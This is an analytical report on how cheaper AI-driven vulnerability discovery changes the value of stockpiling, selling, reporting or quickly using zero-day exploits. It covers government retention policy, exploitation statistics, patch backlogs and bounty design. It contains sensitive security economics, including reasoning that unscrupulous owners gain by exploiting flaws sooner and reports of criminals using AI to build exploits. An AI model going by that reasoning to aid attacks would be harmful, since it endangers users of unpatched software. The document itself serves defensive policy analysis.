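Whether an embargo holds also depends on how many parties have to keep the secret. Jericho lists embargoes that failed without any help from AI, including one in 2023 that a computer-firmware company broke by publishing its own advisory eight days early. Secrecy is particularly hard for Linux, which has many distributors and reviews every patch in public. A company that makes its product alone can write, test and release a fix without telling anyone else, so the kernel's experience is a weaker reason for such a company to give up embargoes.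 Bagnall says Samba is "continuing to muddle along more or less as before".

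## What cheaper discovery does to selling, reporting and using

A secret flaw loses value when other people find it sooner, and it loses more the longer its owner needs it to stay secret. An agency that hopes to read a suspect's messages for years would lose much more than a criminal who plans to attack this weekend.

A simple model, made for this report and not taken from published work, illustrates the difference. It is most useful for showing which assumptions matter.

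### What a secret is worth

Suppose a working exploit gives its owner access worth v dollars a year. That access can end because the maker happens to remove the flaw in an ordinary update, or because somebody else finds the flaw and gets it fixed. If each of these happens at a steady rate, the access is worth:

V = v ÷ (r + m + h)

Here r is the yearly discount rate, which reflects that money next year is worth less than money today. The yearly rate of loss to patches and code changes is m, and the yearly rate of loss to rediscovery is h. Either m or h can be higher than 1, which means the event happens more than once a year on average.

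Ablon and Bogart's RAND study estimated that a secret exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, so m + h is 1 ÷ 6.9, or 0.145. They also estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stockpile each year, which makes h about 0.059 and leaves 0.086 for m. If v is $1 million and r is 0.05, the access is worth $1 million ÷ (0.05 + 0.145), or about $5.1 million.

If somebody else finds a third of such flaws within three months and the makers fix them, h rises to 1.62 and the same access is worth about $570,000, a fall of 89%. The third is Bagnall's rough estimate of the share of valid Samba bugs that people report more than once. He gave no period, so the three months is a guess.

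RAND's two figures are inconsistent, but this hardly affects the result. If the whole 0.145 is rediscovery and code rewrites add another 0.04, the value falls 86%, from $4.3 million to about $580,000. The guess about timing matters more, because if other people need a year to find that third, h is only 0.41 and the access is still worth about $1.8 million.

### How the other choices compare

The table applies the same change in h to four things an owner could do. The bounty is a hypothetical $100,000 and takes 30 days to claim. The sale is for $500,000, with half paid at once and the rest in six monthly instalments that stop if the maker fixes the flaw.

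| Choice | Expected value before | Expected value after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the access for as long as it lasts | $5.1 million | $570,000 | 89% |
| Sell at a fixed price, paid over six months | $496,000 | $410,000 | 17% |
| Report for a bounty | $99,500 | $87,500 | 12% |
| Use at once, for 30 days | $81,500 | $76,500 | 6% |

Stockpiling loses by far the most, because most of its value comes from keeping a flaw secret for years, and the secret will probably no longer last that long. Using a flaw for 30 days loses little, since most secrets last a month even at the higher rate. Waiting 30 days to claim a bounty loses more, because if someone else reports the flaw first, the finder loses the whole reward, while a user would already have had some access. Someone who reports the day after finding the flaw would lose less than half a percent. Competition for rewards also depends on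 how many hunters a program attracts.

The row for selling is too optimistic, because it holds the price fixed. A buyer who wants long-term access should pay up to 89% less, and the seller then collects only part of that lower price. A buyer with an operation planned for next week has much less reason to cut the offer. This fits the market that d'Antoine describes, in which an exploit for heavily searched software keeps its full value only briefly. She compares the old way of doing business to a customer asking for a rock without saying which kind, so suppliers find a good one, polish it and then look for a buyer. That becomes a poor plan when an exploit may lose its value before it sells, and a supplier does better to find out first what the customer needs and when.

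Reporting becomes more attractive relative to stockpiling even if bounties stay the same. Google paid $250,000 for XBOW's Chrome exploit chain. Before the change, an immediate reward of that size was worth more than keeping access only if the access brought in less than about $49,000 a year. After the change, the threshold is about $440,000 a year. A bounty is still worth less than the most valuable uses, but it is now worth more than many uses that previously exceeded it.

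An owner also has more reason to use an exploit now instead of saving it. Suppose using the exploit once will reveal it, and the owner can attack a target today or wait a year for a better one. To justify waiting, next year's target has to be worth about 22% more at the old rates, but almost six times as much at the new ones. IT Brief New Zealand also predicts that attackers will turn flaws into weapons sooner. Cheaper discovery could therefore lead to both smaller stockpiles and more attacks.

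### When a second discovery does not end access

In the model, every rediscovery leads to a fix. This assumption is the most likely to be wrong, because some people who find a flaw want to use it too. If another attacker finds the flaw and keeps quiet, the owner loses exclusivity but the exploit still works. Even a report to the maker ends the access only if someone acts on it.

The next table keeps the rate of second discoveries at 1.62 a year and changes only the share that leads to a prompt fix.

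| Share of second discoveries that lead to a fix | Value of keeping the access | Fall from $5.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| All | $570,000 | 89% |
| Half | $1.06 million | 79% |
| A quarter | $1.85 million | 64% |
| A tenth | $3.35 million | 35% |
| A twentieth | $4.61 million | 10% |

Stockpiling loses more than the bounty does unless the share drops to about 5%. A share that low is plausible, since Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed 5% to 26% of the reports that large programs sent them in bulk. Anthropic's unreviewed reports were at the bottom of that range, with 165 of 3,216 fixed by early November 2026.

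Stockpiles could still be at risk despite the low fix rate. Many of those reports were recent, so the share fixed will probably rise. Maintainers presumably fix the worst flaws first, and the flaws in a government's stockpile are more likely to be among the worst. When finders sent fewer, carefully chosen reports, maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of them. Low fix rates are a good reason to doubt the 89% figure for an obscure open-source library, but a much weaker reason to doubt it for a phone or a browser.

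Large companies can also fall behind on fixing bugs. Renee Dudley and Doris Burke reported, in a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished, that a manager said at a Microsoft meeting in May 2026 that engineers were in "a mad dash" to close the gap between finding and fixing. In April alone, Mythos Preview had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Anyone who already had an exploit for one of those bugs could keep using it until Microsoft released a fix.

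A slow fix helps the owner of the access less than no fix at all. In Lbath and colleagues' sample of reports to the Zero Day Initiative, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. If every rediscovery leads to a fix 119 days later, the access is worth about $860,000 instead of $570,000, which is still 83% below its original value.

The harm a silent second attacker does to a flaw's owner is harder to put into the formula. A careless attacker may get caught and lead the maker to the flaw, so it is fixed sooner. The fix may also come too late to stop others from using the flaw. According to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, within six weeks in October 2026, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. An owner who had been saving that flaw would first have had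 to share it with those attackers and would then have lost it.

### Flaws that few others can find

The second weak point is the use of a single value for h. Bagnall's estimate for Samba covers every flaw people reported, including those that any popular model can recognize. The exploits that governments buy mostly target better-defended products, and they may depend on flaws that ordinary searches miss.

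Two tests suggest how much a searcher can miss. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave public models the exact files that contained six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. The models would probably have done worse searching a whole product, where they would also have had to work out where to look. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on flaws that AI systems had already found and reported. Together the models found most of the flaws, but no single run found most of them. Repeated runs helped, and spreading the same number of runs across different models helped more, because the models missed different flaws.

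So a flaw can survive one search, or even several, and then be found by a patient searcher using a mix of models. Both tests also cover only the models of mid-2026. For a hard flaw, h is better treated as low until a stronger model comes out, when it may jump. The formula assumes a steady rate instead, which makes a five-year plan look safer than it is if the owner expects several new generations of models in that time.

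There is little evidence so far that AI searches are finding the flaws attackers hold. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studied the companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program of early access to Mythos Preview. Attackers were not using the extra flaws these companies found with AI, and the number of zero-day attacks on the companies' products did not change. If the companies had been fixing flaws that others had stockpiled, that number should eventually fall.

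Six months is too short to expect a drop, though. Before the program began, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used in those six months. The companies also see only about four zero-day attacks a month between them, so even a large drop would be hard to tell from chance. The result is consistent with either a low h for attackers' best exploits or a high h whose effect has not yet had time to appear.

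Stockpiling flaws in hard targets could become more profitable if h stays low for those targets. If h doubles from 0.059 to 0.118, the owner breaks even when a year of access becomes 30% more valuable, which could happen if makers fix the easier flaws and buyers have fewer alternatives. At an h of 1.62, a year of access would have to be worth nine times as much. Vlcek's claim that AI raises the value of flaws only one party can find is therefore believable for a modest rise in rediscovery, but not for one as large as Samba's figure might suggest.

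### Buyers who search for themselves

Pesoli and colleagues point out that the price of a flaw depends partly on what the buyer could use instead. Cheaper discovery changes those alternatives. A buyer who can produce an equivalent exploit for $100,000 has no reason to pay an outsider $500,000, even if the access is worth millions.

The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote 948 working exploits for $1.2 million, or under $1,300 per exploit, including the cost of failed attempts. The exploits give full control of a machine to someone who already has an account on it. Because the flaws were already known, the price excludes the cost of finding new ones, and the exploits pose little threat to updated machines. But an agency that has a secret flaw no longer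 needs to pay a specialist for months to write the exploit.

d'Antoine mentions a more awkward possibility for sellers. Some customers may only *believe* that they have a shortcut to all the exploits they need, and stop buying for that reason. She also points out that a researcher who searches with somebody else's AI tools may reveal the flaw to a third party, which could spoil it before the sale. She runs an exploit company, so she has reason to warn customers against doing without one, but a buyer should want to know the answer to the second question in any case.

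Searching in-house makes selling less attractive but doesn't make stockpiling any more attractive. It does help buyers who need continuous access, because they can replace each exploit as it fails. At the new rates, exploits fail about 12 times as often, so continuous access becomes cheaper only if the cost of a replacement falls by more than a factor of 12.

XBOW's Chrome chain falls close to that line. XBOW's researcher estimated that the job would once have taken four people six to nine months. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $580,000 to $860,000 of labor, or 12 to 18 times the cost of his six days of work and $40,000 in AI charges. But this comparison excludes his months of preparation. With those included, keeping permanent access to a product like Chrome might well cost more than it used to, even though each exploit costs less.

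None of these objections reverses the result in every case. A well-chosen stockpile keeps most of its value if second discoveries rarely lead to fixes, or if its flaws remain very hard to find. Neither is likely for easily found flaws in software whose makers fix them quickly, so the owner of such a flaw has good reason to report it or, if unscrupulous, to use it soon.

### What governments should keep

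Jason Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the coming flood of AI-found vulnerabilities requires changes to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which US officials decide which flaws to keep secret. In an article that Schneier highlights, Hathaway describes a growing tension between the government's interests in attacking and defending, now that both the United States and China have AI that finds flaws.

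One tempting argument is that agencies should disclose more because their secrets are worth less. It doesn't quite work, since a secret that won't last long also has less time to do harm. Suppose hostile parties find the flaw at a rate of a per year, and each of them does D dollars of damage to the public. Then:

net value of keeping the flaw = (v − a × D) ÷ (r + m + h)

A larger h shrinks the whole result but cannot turn a gain into a loss. The decision depends on whether v is larger than a × D. If it is not, the agency should disclose, however long the secret might last.

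The strongest argument for disclosing more is that cheaper discovery probably also raises *a*. With *v* at $1 million and *a* at 0.059, keeping a flaw is justified if a hostile finder would do less than about $17 million of damage. If *a* rises to 1.62, that limit falls to about $620,000. A flaw in software that hospitals or banks use could easily cause more damage than that.

Nobody knows the value of a for real stockpiles. Herr and colleagues mention one small clue from the NSA hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers leaked. Somebody else had already found and used one of five serious flaws in the leak, and the software's maker had patched it. They caution that we can infer little about the rest of the agency's collection from five flaws. They also observe that different groups look for different flaws. An intelligence agency has the skill to combine several awkward flaws into a working exploit,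 while a less capable group may need one that works immediately. This difference used to give an agency's best material some protection, but it probably gives less now that models can combine flaws too.

An agency could estimate the risk for a particular flaw by running public models on the same code to see whether they find it. The results in *HoF-Bench* suggest using several models and many runs. Even if 100 runs all miss the flaw, the chance of finding it on any one run could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, outsiders making 1,000 similar runs a year would find it about 30 times. The test is therefore better at identifying flaws an agency should disclose than at proving that one is safe to keep.

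It would also make sense to ask how the agency found the flaw. A flaw found through a simple request to a public model has many potential finders, including in rival states, while one that took years of work on a little-known chip has few. In 2017, Herr and Schneier asked for evidence rather than speculation about the costs on both sides, and records of how agencies found the flaws they hold would be some of the most useful evidence.

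A third option is to use the flaw briefly and then disclose it. When secrets lasted for years, the first 90 days provided less than 5% of the total value of keeping one, so an agency that disclosed that soon gave up nearly all of the value. At the higher rate, the first 90 days provide about 35%, and an agency with a specific operation in mind might get everything it needs in that time. The public is still at risk during those 90 days, so this option makes sense only when v is already larger than a × D.

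Disclosing a flaw only helps if it leads to a fix. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) says that for private disclosure to protect people, attackers must not already know about the flaw, the maker must patch it before they find it, and users must install the patch before attackers can use it to work out what the flaw was. AI makes all three conditions harder to meet. If an agency discloses a flaw to a maker that has no time to fix it, the public is still exposed and the agency can still use the flaw.

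Landolt and colleagues then model the race as a game. The attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit and use it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for people to install it. Because the defender's process takes longer, a better model helps defenders if they get it first, but giving it to both sides at once doesn't help them and can make matters worse. The inputs came from a panel of language models asked to act as forecasters, so the estimated size of the benefit is unreliable, but the reasoning about the defender's longer process is sound.

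Early access for defenders affects the retention decision because it raises h without raising a. Makers fix some of the flaws in the government's stockpile while hostile states are still searching with older tools. The stockpile shrinks, but keeping the remaining flaws does not become more dangerous until the model, or one like it, is available to everyone. After that, a could rise quickly, so an agency should review its stockpile before a powerful model becomes public.

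The US government has also set up a program called Gold Eagle to coordinate the handling of AI-found flaws. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts called the government's promises for it overblown, but thought it could help organizations decide what to patch first. That would be useful because when agencies disclose a flaw, organizations have to weigh it against thousands of others.

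Police forces often buy access to a suspect's phone when encryption keeps them out. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) summarizes cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that companies may use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone can exploit them. Government agencies would then have fewer exploits to keep or disclose, and the remaining ones would cost more. Whether Green is right depends on whether companies fix flaws in old code faster than they add new ones.

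### Criminals who need only a few days

A criminal who steals data or locks up victims' files for ransom may need access for only a few days. For a three-day attack that starts at once, the rise in h from 0.059 to 1.62 lowers the expected value by less than 1%. The rise lowers it much more if the criminal still has to build the exploit. At the higher rate, a criminal who takes 30 days to build it has a 13% chance of losing the flaw before the attack starts. If AI cuts the building time to six days, the chance falls to about 3%.

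In May 2026, Google disclosed what it called the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working zero-day exploit. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source server management tool, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The group planned to attack many victims at once, which makes sense for a flaw that may not stay usable for long. Mistakes in how the group set up the exploit probably hindered the attack, and Google told the tool's maker, which released a patch.

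Criminals can also take the cheaper option of waiting for someone else's discovery to become public, then attacking whoever has not updated. d'Antoine notes that a public flaw remains useful for as long as the target runs a vulnerable version, and some old systems never get a fix. Criminals don't lose this access when someone else rediscovers the flaw. It is not yet clear whether attackers as a whole are moving faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation, while Lbath and colleagues find no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack.

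## What happens to flaws after they are found

If secret flaws now lose their value sooner, the people who hold them have a reason to use them sooner. Attack records show little sign of such a rush so far. Attackers are using somewhat more flaws than in 2025, but the number of published flaws has grown much faster, and repairs have not kept up with discoveries.

### Attacks in the first half of 2026

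Most published flaws get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public international list. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, keeps a catalogue of flaws that it has evidence attackers have used. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the catalogue gained 495 flaws between January and June, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of flaws published rose by 45% between the same two periods. The number of newly exploited flaws was equal to 1.4% of the number published, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

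VulnCheck also records how long after publication the first known attack came:

| First known attack | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 days to a year later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

If owners hurry to use their secret flaws, those flaws should appear in the top row, which fell from an average of 128 per half-year in 2025 to 116. The second row nearly doubled, from 40 per half-year to 75, but it counts flaws that were already public when the first known attacks came. That increase is more like what we would expect if AI were helping attackers turn announcements into exploits.

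Even this increase may only reflect timing. When VulnCheck groups flaws by publication date instead, it finds that attackers used roughly 200 of those published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The earlier figures presumably cover half-years too, since the table has 336 such flaws for all of 2025. If so, the count for the first half of 2025 was about the same as for the first half of 2026.

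The median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days to 80. Some attackers may well be getting faster. The median also falls when fewer old flaws enter the catalogue, and the share of flaws that had been public for over a year dropped from 36% to 30%.

### Whether attackers use the flaws that AI finds

VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities that public records attribute to AI-assisted discovery, and found evidence of attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. Since this is close to the overall rate of 1.4%, VulnCheck concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely than others to be attacked.

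I would not put much weight on that comparison.

 

Fourteen is a small number, and a true rate anywhere between about 0.7% and 2.2% could easily produce it. The 1.4% also includes the 148 flaws that had been public for more than a year, and without them the rate is below 1%. AI-found flaws are presumably nearly all recent, so attackers may use them slightly more often than other new flaws.

A bigger problem is that most AI-found flaws may not be labeled. The 1,061 labeled flaws are equivalent to only about 3% of the roughly 35,000 published in those six months, yet *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the year's surge to AI. If he is right, VulnCheck is comparing the labeled flaws with a group that contains most of the AI-found ones.

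It is also too early to judge. Of the 495 flaws, 304 had been public for more than a month before the first known attack, so many flaws from early 2026 may still be added to the catalogue. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) notes that the main AI bug-hunting programs started only in April and May, so the first half of the year barely covers them.

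### The rest of 2026

By November 13, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 published flaws for the year, about twice as many as in all of 2025. Cornelißen reports that the exploited share was still about 1.4%. Taken literally, that share would mean about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with 884 in 2025.

The true number is probably lower. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that draws on several catalogues, shows 674 newly listed flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or about 84 a month. That is barely more than VulnCheck's monthly average for the first half, so the 1.4% may be the first-half figure repeated. CISA's own, smaller catalogue grew faster. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that additions to it rose 37% in a year, while published flaws rose 105%.

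The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall without attackers losing interest. Zero Day Clock does not calculate this share, partly because more organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which adds published flaws without adding attacks. Makers also find and publish many flaws in their own products. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, compared with an average of about 100 a month before June, and attackers had exploited one of them. Attackers may never have been able to exploit most of the extra flaws.

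VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 flaws credited to Anthropic by early November, with known attacks on only two. One was in Ghost, a publishing program for websites, and VulnCheck saw attackers try to exploit it on its decoy machines.

### Zero-days that attackers used

Google's yearly count is more relevant to the prediction because it covers only flaws that attackers used before a patch was available. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 such flaws in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Criminals seeking money used nine of the 90, up from five the year before. Because the count ends before the models of 2026, it can't test the prediction, but it can serve as a baseline for later years.

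It also covers only attacks that were detected and disclosed. All 90 flaws now have patches, so exploits that still work in secret, the kind governments pay most for, are missing. Attacks on browsers fell to less than 10% of the total, which Charrier and colleagues attribute partly to better browser security and partly to attackers getting better at hiding. Routers and similar devices often lack the monitoring software that would reveal an attack.

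A maker that uses AI to find a flaw in its product may check its records and discover that someone has been exploiting it for years. Cheaper discovery could therefore raise the count of flaws known to have been exploited without any increase in attacks.

The AI-built zero-day that Google disclosed in May 2026 shows how hard it is to tell who used AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) explains that the exploit's code was full of tutorial-style comments, had textbook formatting, and included an invented severity score. From these signs, Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped the criminals find and exploit the flaw. The style is good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, and a more careful criminal could have deleted the comments.

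The flaw was a plausible one for a model to find. The programmer had written an exception into the login check that trusted something it should not have, and conventional testing tools, which look for crashes, tend to miss such mistakes. Google thinks it may have stopped the planned mass attack by finding the exploit first. Its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said other AI-developed zero-days are probably in circulation, according to California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*. He may well be right, but one confirmed case doesn't show how common they are.

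### Repairs at HackerOne

The bounty company HackerOne received 46,947 reports in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier. Rice (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, reports that about a quarter were valid, the same share as before, but the number of flaws that customers fixed rose by only 19%. For example, if customers fixed 80 of every 100 valid reports a year earlier, they would now fix about 95 of every 176, or 54%.

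Another HackerOne post, Aggarwal and Singh's *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*, reports that the number of flaws fixed each month fell by about 46% over the twelve months to March 2026. HackerOne does not reconcile this with the 19% rise that Rice reported. According to both posts, repairs fell far behind reports. Both end by advertising HackerOne's service for dealing with the problem.

Aggarwal and Singh also report that the backlog of unfixed critical flaws grew about 25-fold. This is less dramatic than it sounds if the count started near zero, because a backlog that gains the same number of flaws every month is twelve times as large after twelve months as after one. The share of critical flaws that customers fixed is a more useful measure, and it fell from over 83% to under 40%.

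That fall also makes HackerOne's good news less reassuring. The median time to fix a critical flaw dropped to under 15 days, but that median presumably includes only flaws that customers have fixed. If they fix fewer than half of critical flaws, most remain open and are not counted in the 15-day figure.

### Anthropic's public ledger

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The figures for May come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*:

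| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May. VulnCheck counts only 217 repairs, rather than 629, and calls the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed", while the count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The larger count is the better measure of repairs.

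Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck also mistakenly treats the more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people found the flaws before Anthropic reported them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives better evidence of rediscovery. It identifies 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, though some of those patches may have come from a second finder and others from ordinary code changes.

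Human review is the slowest step before a report goes out. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, some of them duplicates, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the reports those firms reviewed. Anyone with a similar model could find the remaining flaws in the meantime. Skipping the review gets reports out sooner but doesn't seem to get flaws fixed sooner. Maintainers had patched the flaws in about 5% of the unreviewed reports and, by subtraction, about a quarter of the reviewed ones, though they may also have had the reviewed reports for longer.

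Some unfixed reports probably matter little. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The ledger also leaves out flaws that Anthropic's partners find and fix in their own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) puts the total for Project Glasswing at at least 129,000 verified flaws, so the ledger is a poor guide to how quickly large companies fix flaws.

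### When a repair destroys a secret's value

A second finder's report ends the owner's access only after the maintainer has released a patch and the target has installed it. In the earlier model, the value of the access fell from $5.1 million to $570,000 if every rediscovery led to a prompt fix. If 40% do, about the rate for critical flaws at HackerOne, the access is worth about $1.3 million in the same model. At the 12% rate in Anthropic's ledger, it is worth about $3 million. Both values are probably too high, because they assume that nobody will ever fix the flaws that are still unfixed.

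Publishing a flaw can end its secrecy even if there is no patch. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. If maintainers can't patch flaws in time, other attackers will learn of some while they are still exploitable. Someone who already had a secret exploit for one of these flaws would then no longer have exclusive access.

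Organizations are also slow to install fixes. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* summarizes a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organizations, which had fully fixed only 26% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using. The median time to a fix was 43 days. A ransomware gang that will take any victim can keep using a flaw for months against organizations that haven't updated, whereas a spy who needs access to one particular phone may lose it when that phone updates itself.

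### Cheaper ways in

Many attackers do not need a secret flaw. VulnCheck's figures include 55 flaws that had been public for more than four years before the first known attack. Verizon found that nearly half of the flaws attackers kept using were old ones, most of them published before 2024.

AI is reducing the work needed to exploit public flaws. Google saw APT45, a North Korean hacking group, send a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and test exploits for them. The group was building a larger collection of working exploits than it could practically have managed by hand, without having to find new flaws.

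Attackers can also use stolen passwords, the other cheap substitute, together with an exploit. The criminals' AI-built zero-day bypassed the second login step but only worked with a valid username and password, so it would have made stolen passwords more useful.

Attackers may be relying less on stolen passwords. Verizon now ranks exploiting flaws as the most common way for attackers to get in. Rapid7, a security company, reports that 62% of the flaws attackers exploited in the second quarter of 2026 required neither a stolen password nor any action by the victim, up from 53% a year earlier. Many of the easiest targets are websites. A third of the flaws in VulnCheck's catalogue for the first half of the year were in software for managing website content, mostly WordPress add-ons.

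As long as so many systems stay unpatched, most criminals have little reason to pay for a zero-day or to hurry to use one. If organizations installed patches within days, publicly known flaws would become much less useful, and some of those criminals would have to look for secret ones.

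## How rewards affect what bounty hunters do

Bounty programs can attract many extra reports once searching is cheap, because they pay only the first person to report each flaw. When makers are slow to fix flaws, more reports can lengthen the queue without making anyone safer.

### A race for one reward

Suppose, as an illustration, that a maker offers a reward B for one flaw. Everyone who looks for the flaw spends c, finds it and sends in a report, and each person has the same chance of being first. If N people take part, each can expect to win B ÷ N. More people join as long as that is more than c, so in the end:

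number of reports = B ÷ c

With a $5,000 reward and a search cost of $1,000 per person, five people send reports. If AI cuts the search cost to $50, 100 people do. If each report costs $100 to triage, the maker's triage bill rises from $500 to $10,000, but the maker still learns about only one flaw. The hunters are no better off, since together they spend $5,000 on searching in both cases.

The maker could cut the reward to $1,000, which would reduce the number of reports to 20 and the triage bill to $2,000. But the cut would also drive away anyone whose search costs more than $1,000. If finding the next flaw takes a specialist $3,000 of work, that specialist won't look for it, even with no rivals.

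Real programs are less crowded than this. Before the current AI tools, 30% to 40% of submissions were duplicates, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022). That is about one and a half reports per finding. Hunters don't all look for the same flaw, and many find nothing.

*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models a more general version of the race, in which people have different search costs and each has only some chance of finding the flaw. In a very large crowd, only the people with the lowest costs search. The expected number of searchers is B ÷ c multiplied by the chance that somebody finds the flaw, so the simple formula, B ÷ c, is nearly right when somebody is almost certain to find it.

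In this model, the best reward for the maker to offer falls as search costs fall. Suppose finding the flaw is worth $100,000 to the maker, and each searcher has a 50% chance of finding it. If the lowest search cost falls from $1,000 to $50, the best reward falls from about $8,000 to about $690, but the expected number of searchers rises from eight to 14. The model leaves out triage, and including it would lower the best reward further.

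In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024) were trying to attract more bounty hunters. They suggested that a software maker with a small budget could plant an easy flaw in its own product and pay people to find it, since some of them would also find real flaws. Now that AI makes easy flaws so cheap to find, a planted one might mostly attract more duplicate reports.

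### Paying by difficulty

The maker can pay less for easy flaws and more for hard ones instead of cutting every reward. In the simple race, a $250 reward for a flaw that costs $50 to find attracts five reports, as does a $10,000 reward for a flaw that costs $2,000 to find. Google moved in this direction in 2026, when it cut standard Chrome rewards but raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million, as SecurityWeek reported.

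This is difficult because the maker has to judge how hard a flaw was to find separately from how much harm it could do. A simple prompt might turn up a critical flaw. The maker could run public models on the code and pay the lower rate if they also find the flaw. But hunters would have to trust the maker to run this test honestly, and a model that already has the report will find the flaw more easily.

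*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes an older proposal that avoids this judgment by starting with a low reward and raising it steadily. Someone who finds an easy flaw must report it early, before a rival does, and so receives little. A hard flaw goes unreported until the reward is high enough to justify the work. But a hunter who has already found a hard flaw can earn more by keeping it secret while the reward rises, and an attacker may find it in the meantime.

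### Deposits and reputation

The maker can also raise the cost of taking part, perhaps by requiring a working exploit. In the race with a $5,000 reward and a $50 search cost, an extra $950 of work per report would reduce the number of reports from 100 to five. Cutting the reward to $250 would also leave five reports, but it would drive away the specialist whose search costs $3,000. With the $5,000 reward and the extra work, that specialist could still make a profit if nobody else found the flaw.

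A deposit works differently, because careful hunters usually get it back. The bounty platform Cantina keeps a deposit only if the report is spam or a low-effort AI report. If the deposit is $100, a hunter who loses it on 5% of reports pays an average of $5 per report, while one who loses it on 95% pays $95. This is a good way to discourage people who don't check their findings, but it does little about valid duplicates, since an extra $5 per report would only reduce the 100 reports in our race to 91.

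A reputation requirement limits reports from people without a good record. This can keep out careless hunters and duplicate reports, but it also keeps out newcomers, even though first-time finders received most of the credits that Lbath and colleagues counted in 2026.

### Searching one's own code first

A maker can run the same AI tools as bounty hunters and fix the flaws it finds before anyone else reports them. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) explains why this may be a better use of money than paying for outside reports. A report is worth little if the maker would have found and patched the flaw anyway, or if no attacker would ever have found it. Cheaper searching makes it more likely that the maker would have found the flaw, and less likely that attackers would never have found it. The reports most worth paying for are therefore about flaws that the maker's own search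 would miss but an attacker might find.

Makers who search their own software also have to triage the findings. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an AI scan of curl, the file-transfer tool whose development Stenberg leads. The curl team confirmed five of the 45 findings as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and the change recommended in the remaining one would have created the vulnerability that the finding described.

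That is nine findings to check for each vulnerability, or $900 at $100 each, plus the cost of the scan. A bounty could cost about the same. If a quarter of reports are valid, as at HackerOne, the maker has to read four for each valid one. At $100 per report plus a $500 reward, that is also $900. So the maker's own search isn't always cheaper, but it can happen before release, when attackers can't use the flaws yet. Some of the 36 ordinary bugs were presumably worth fixing as well.

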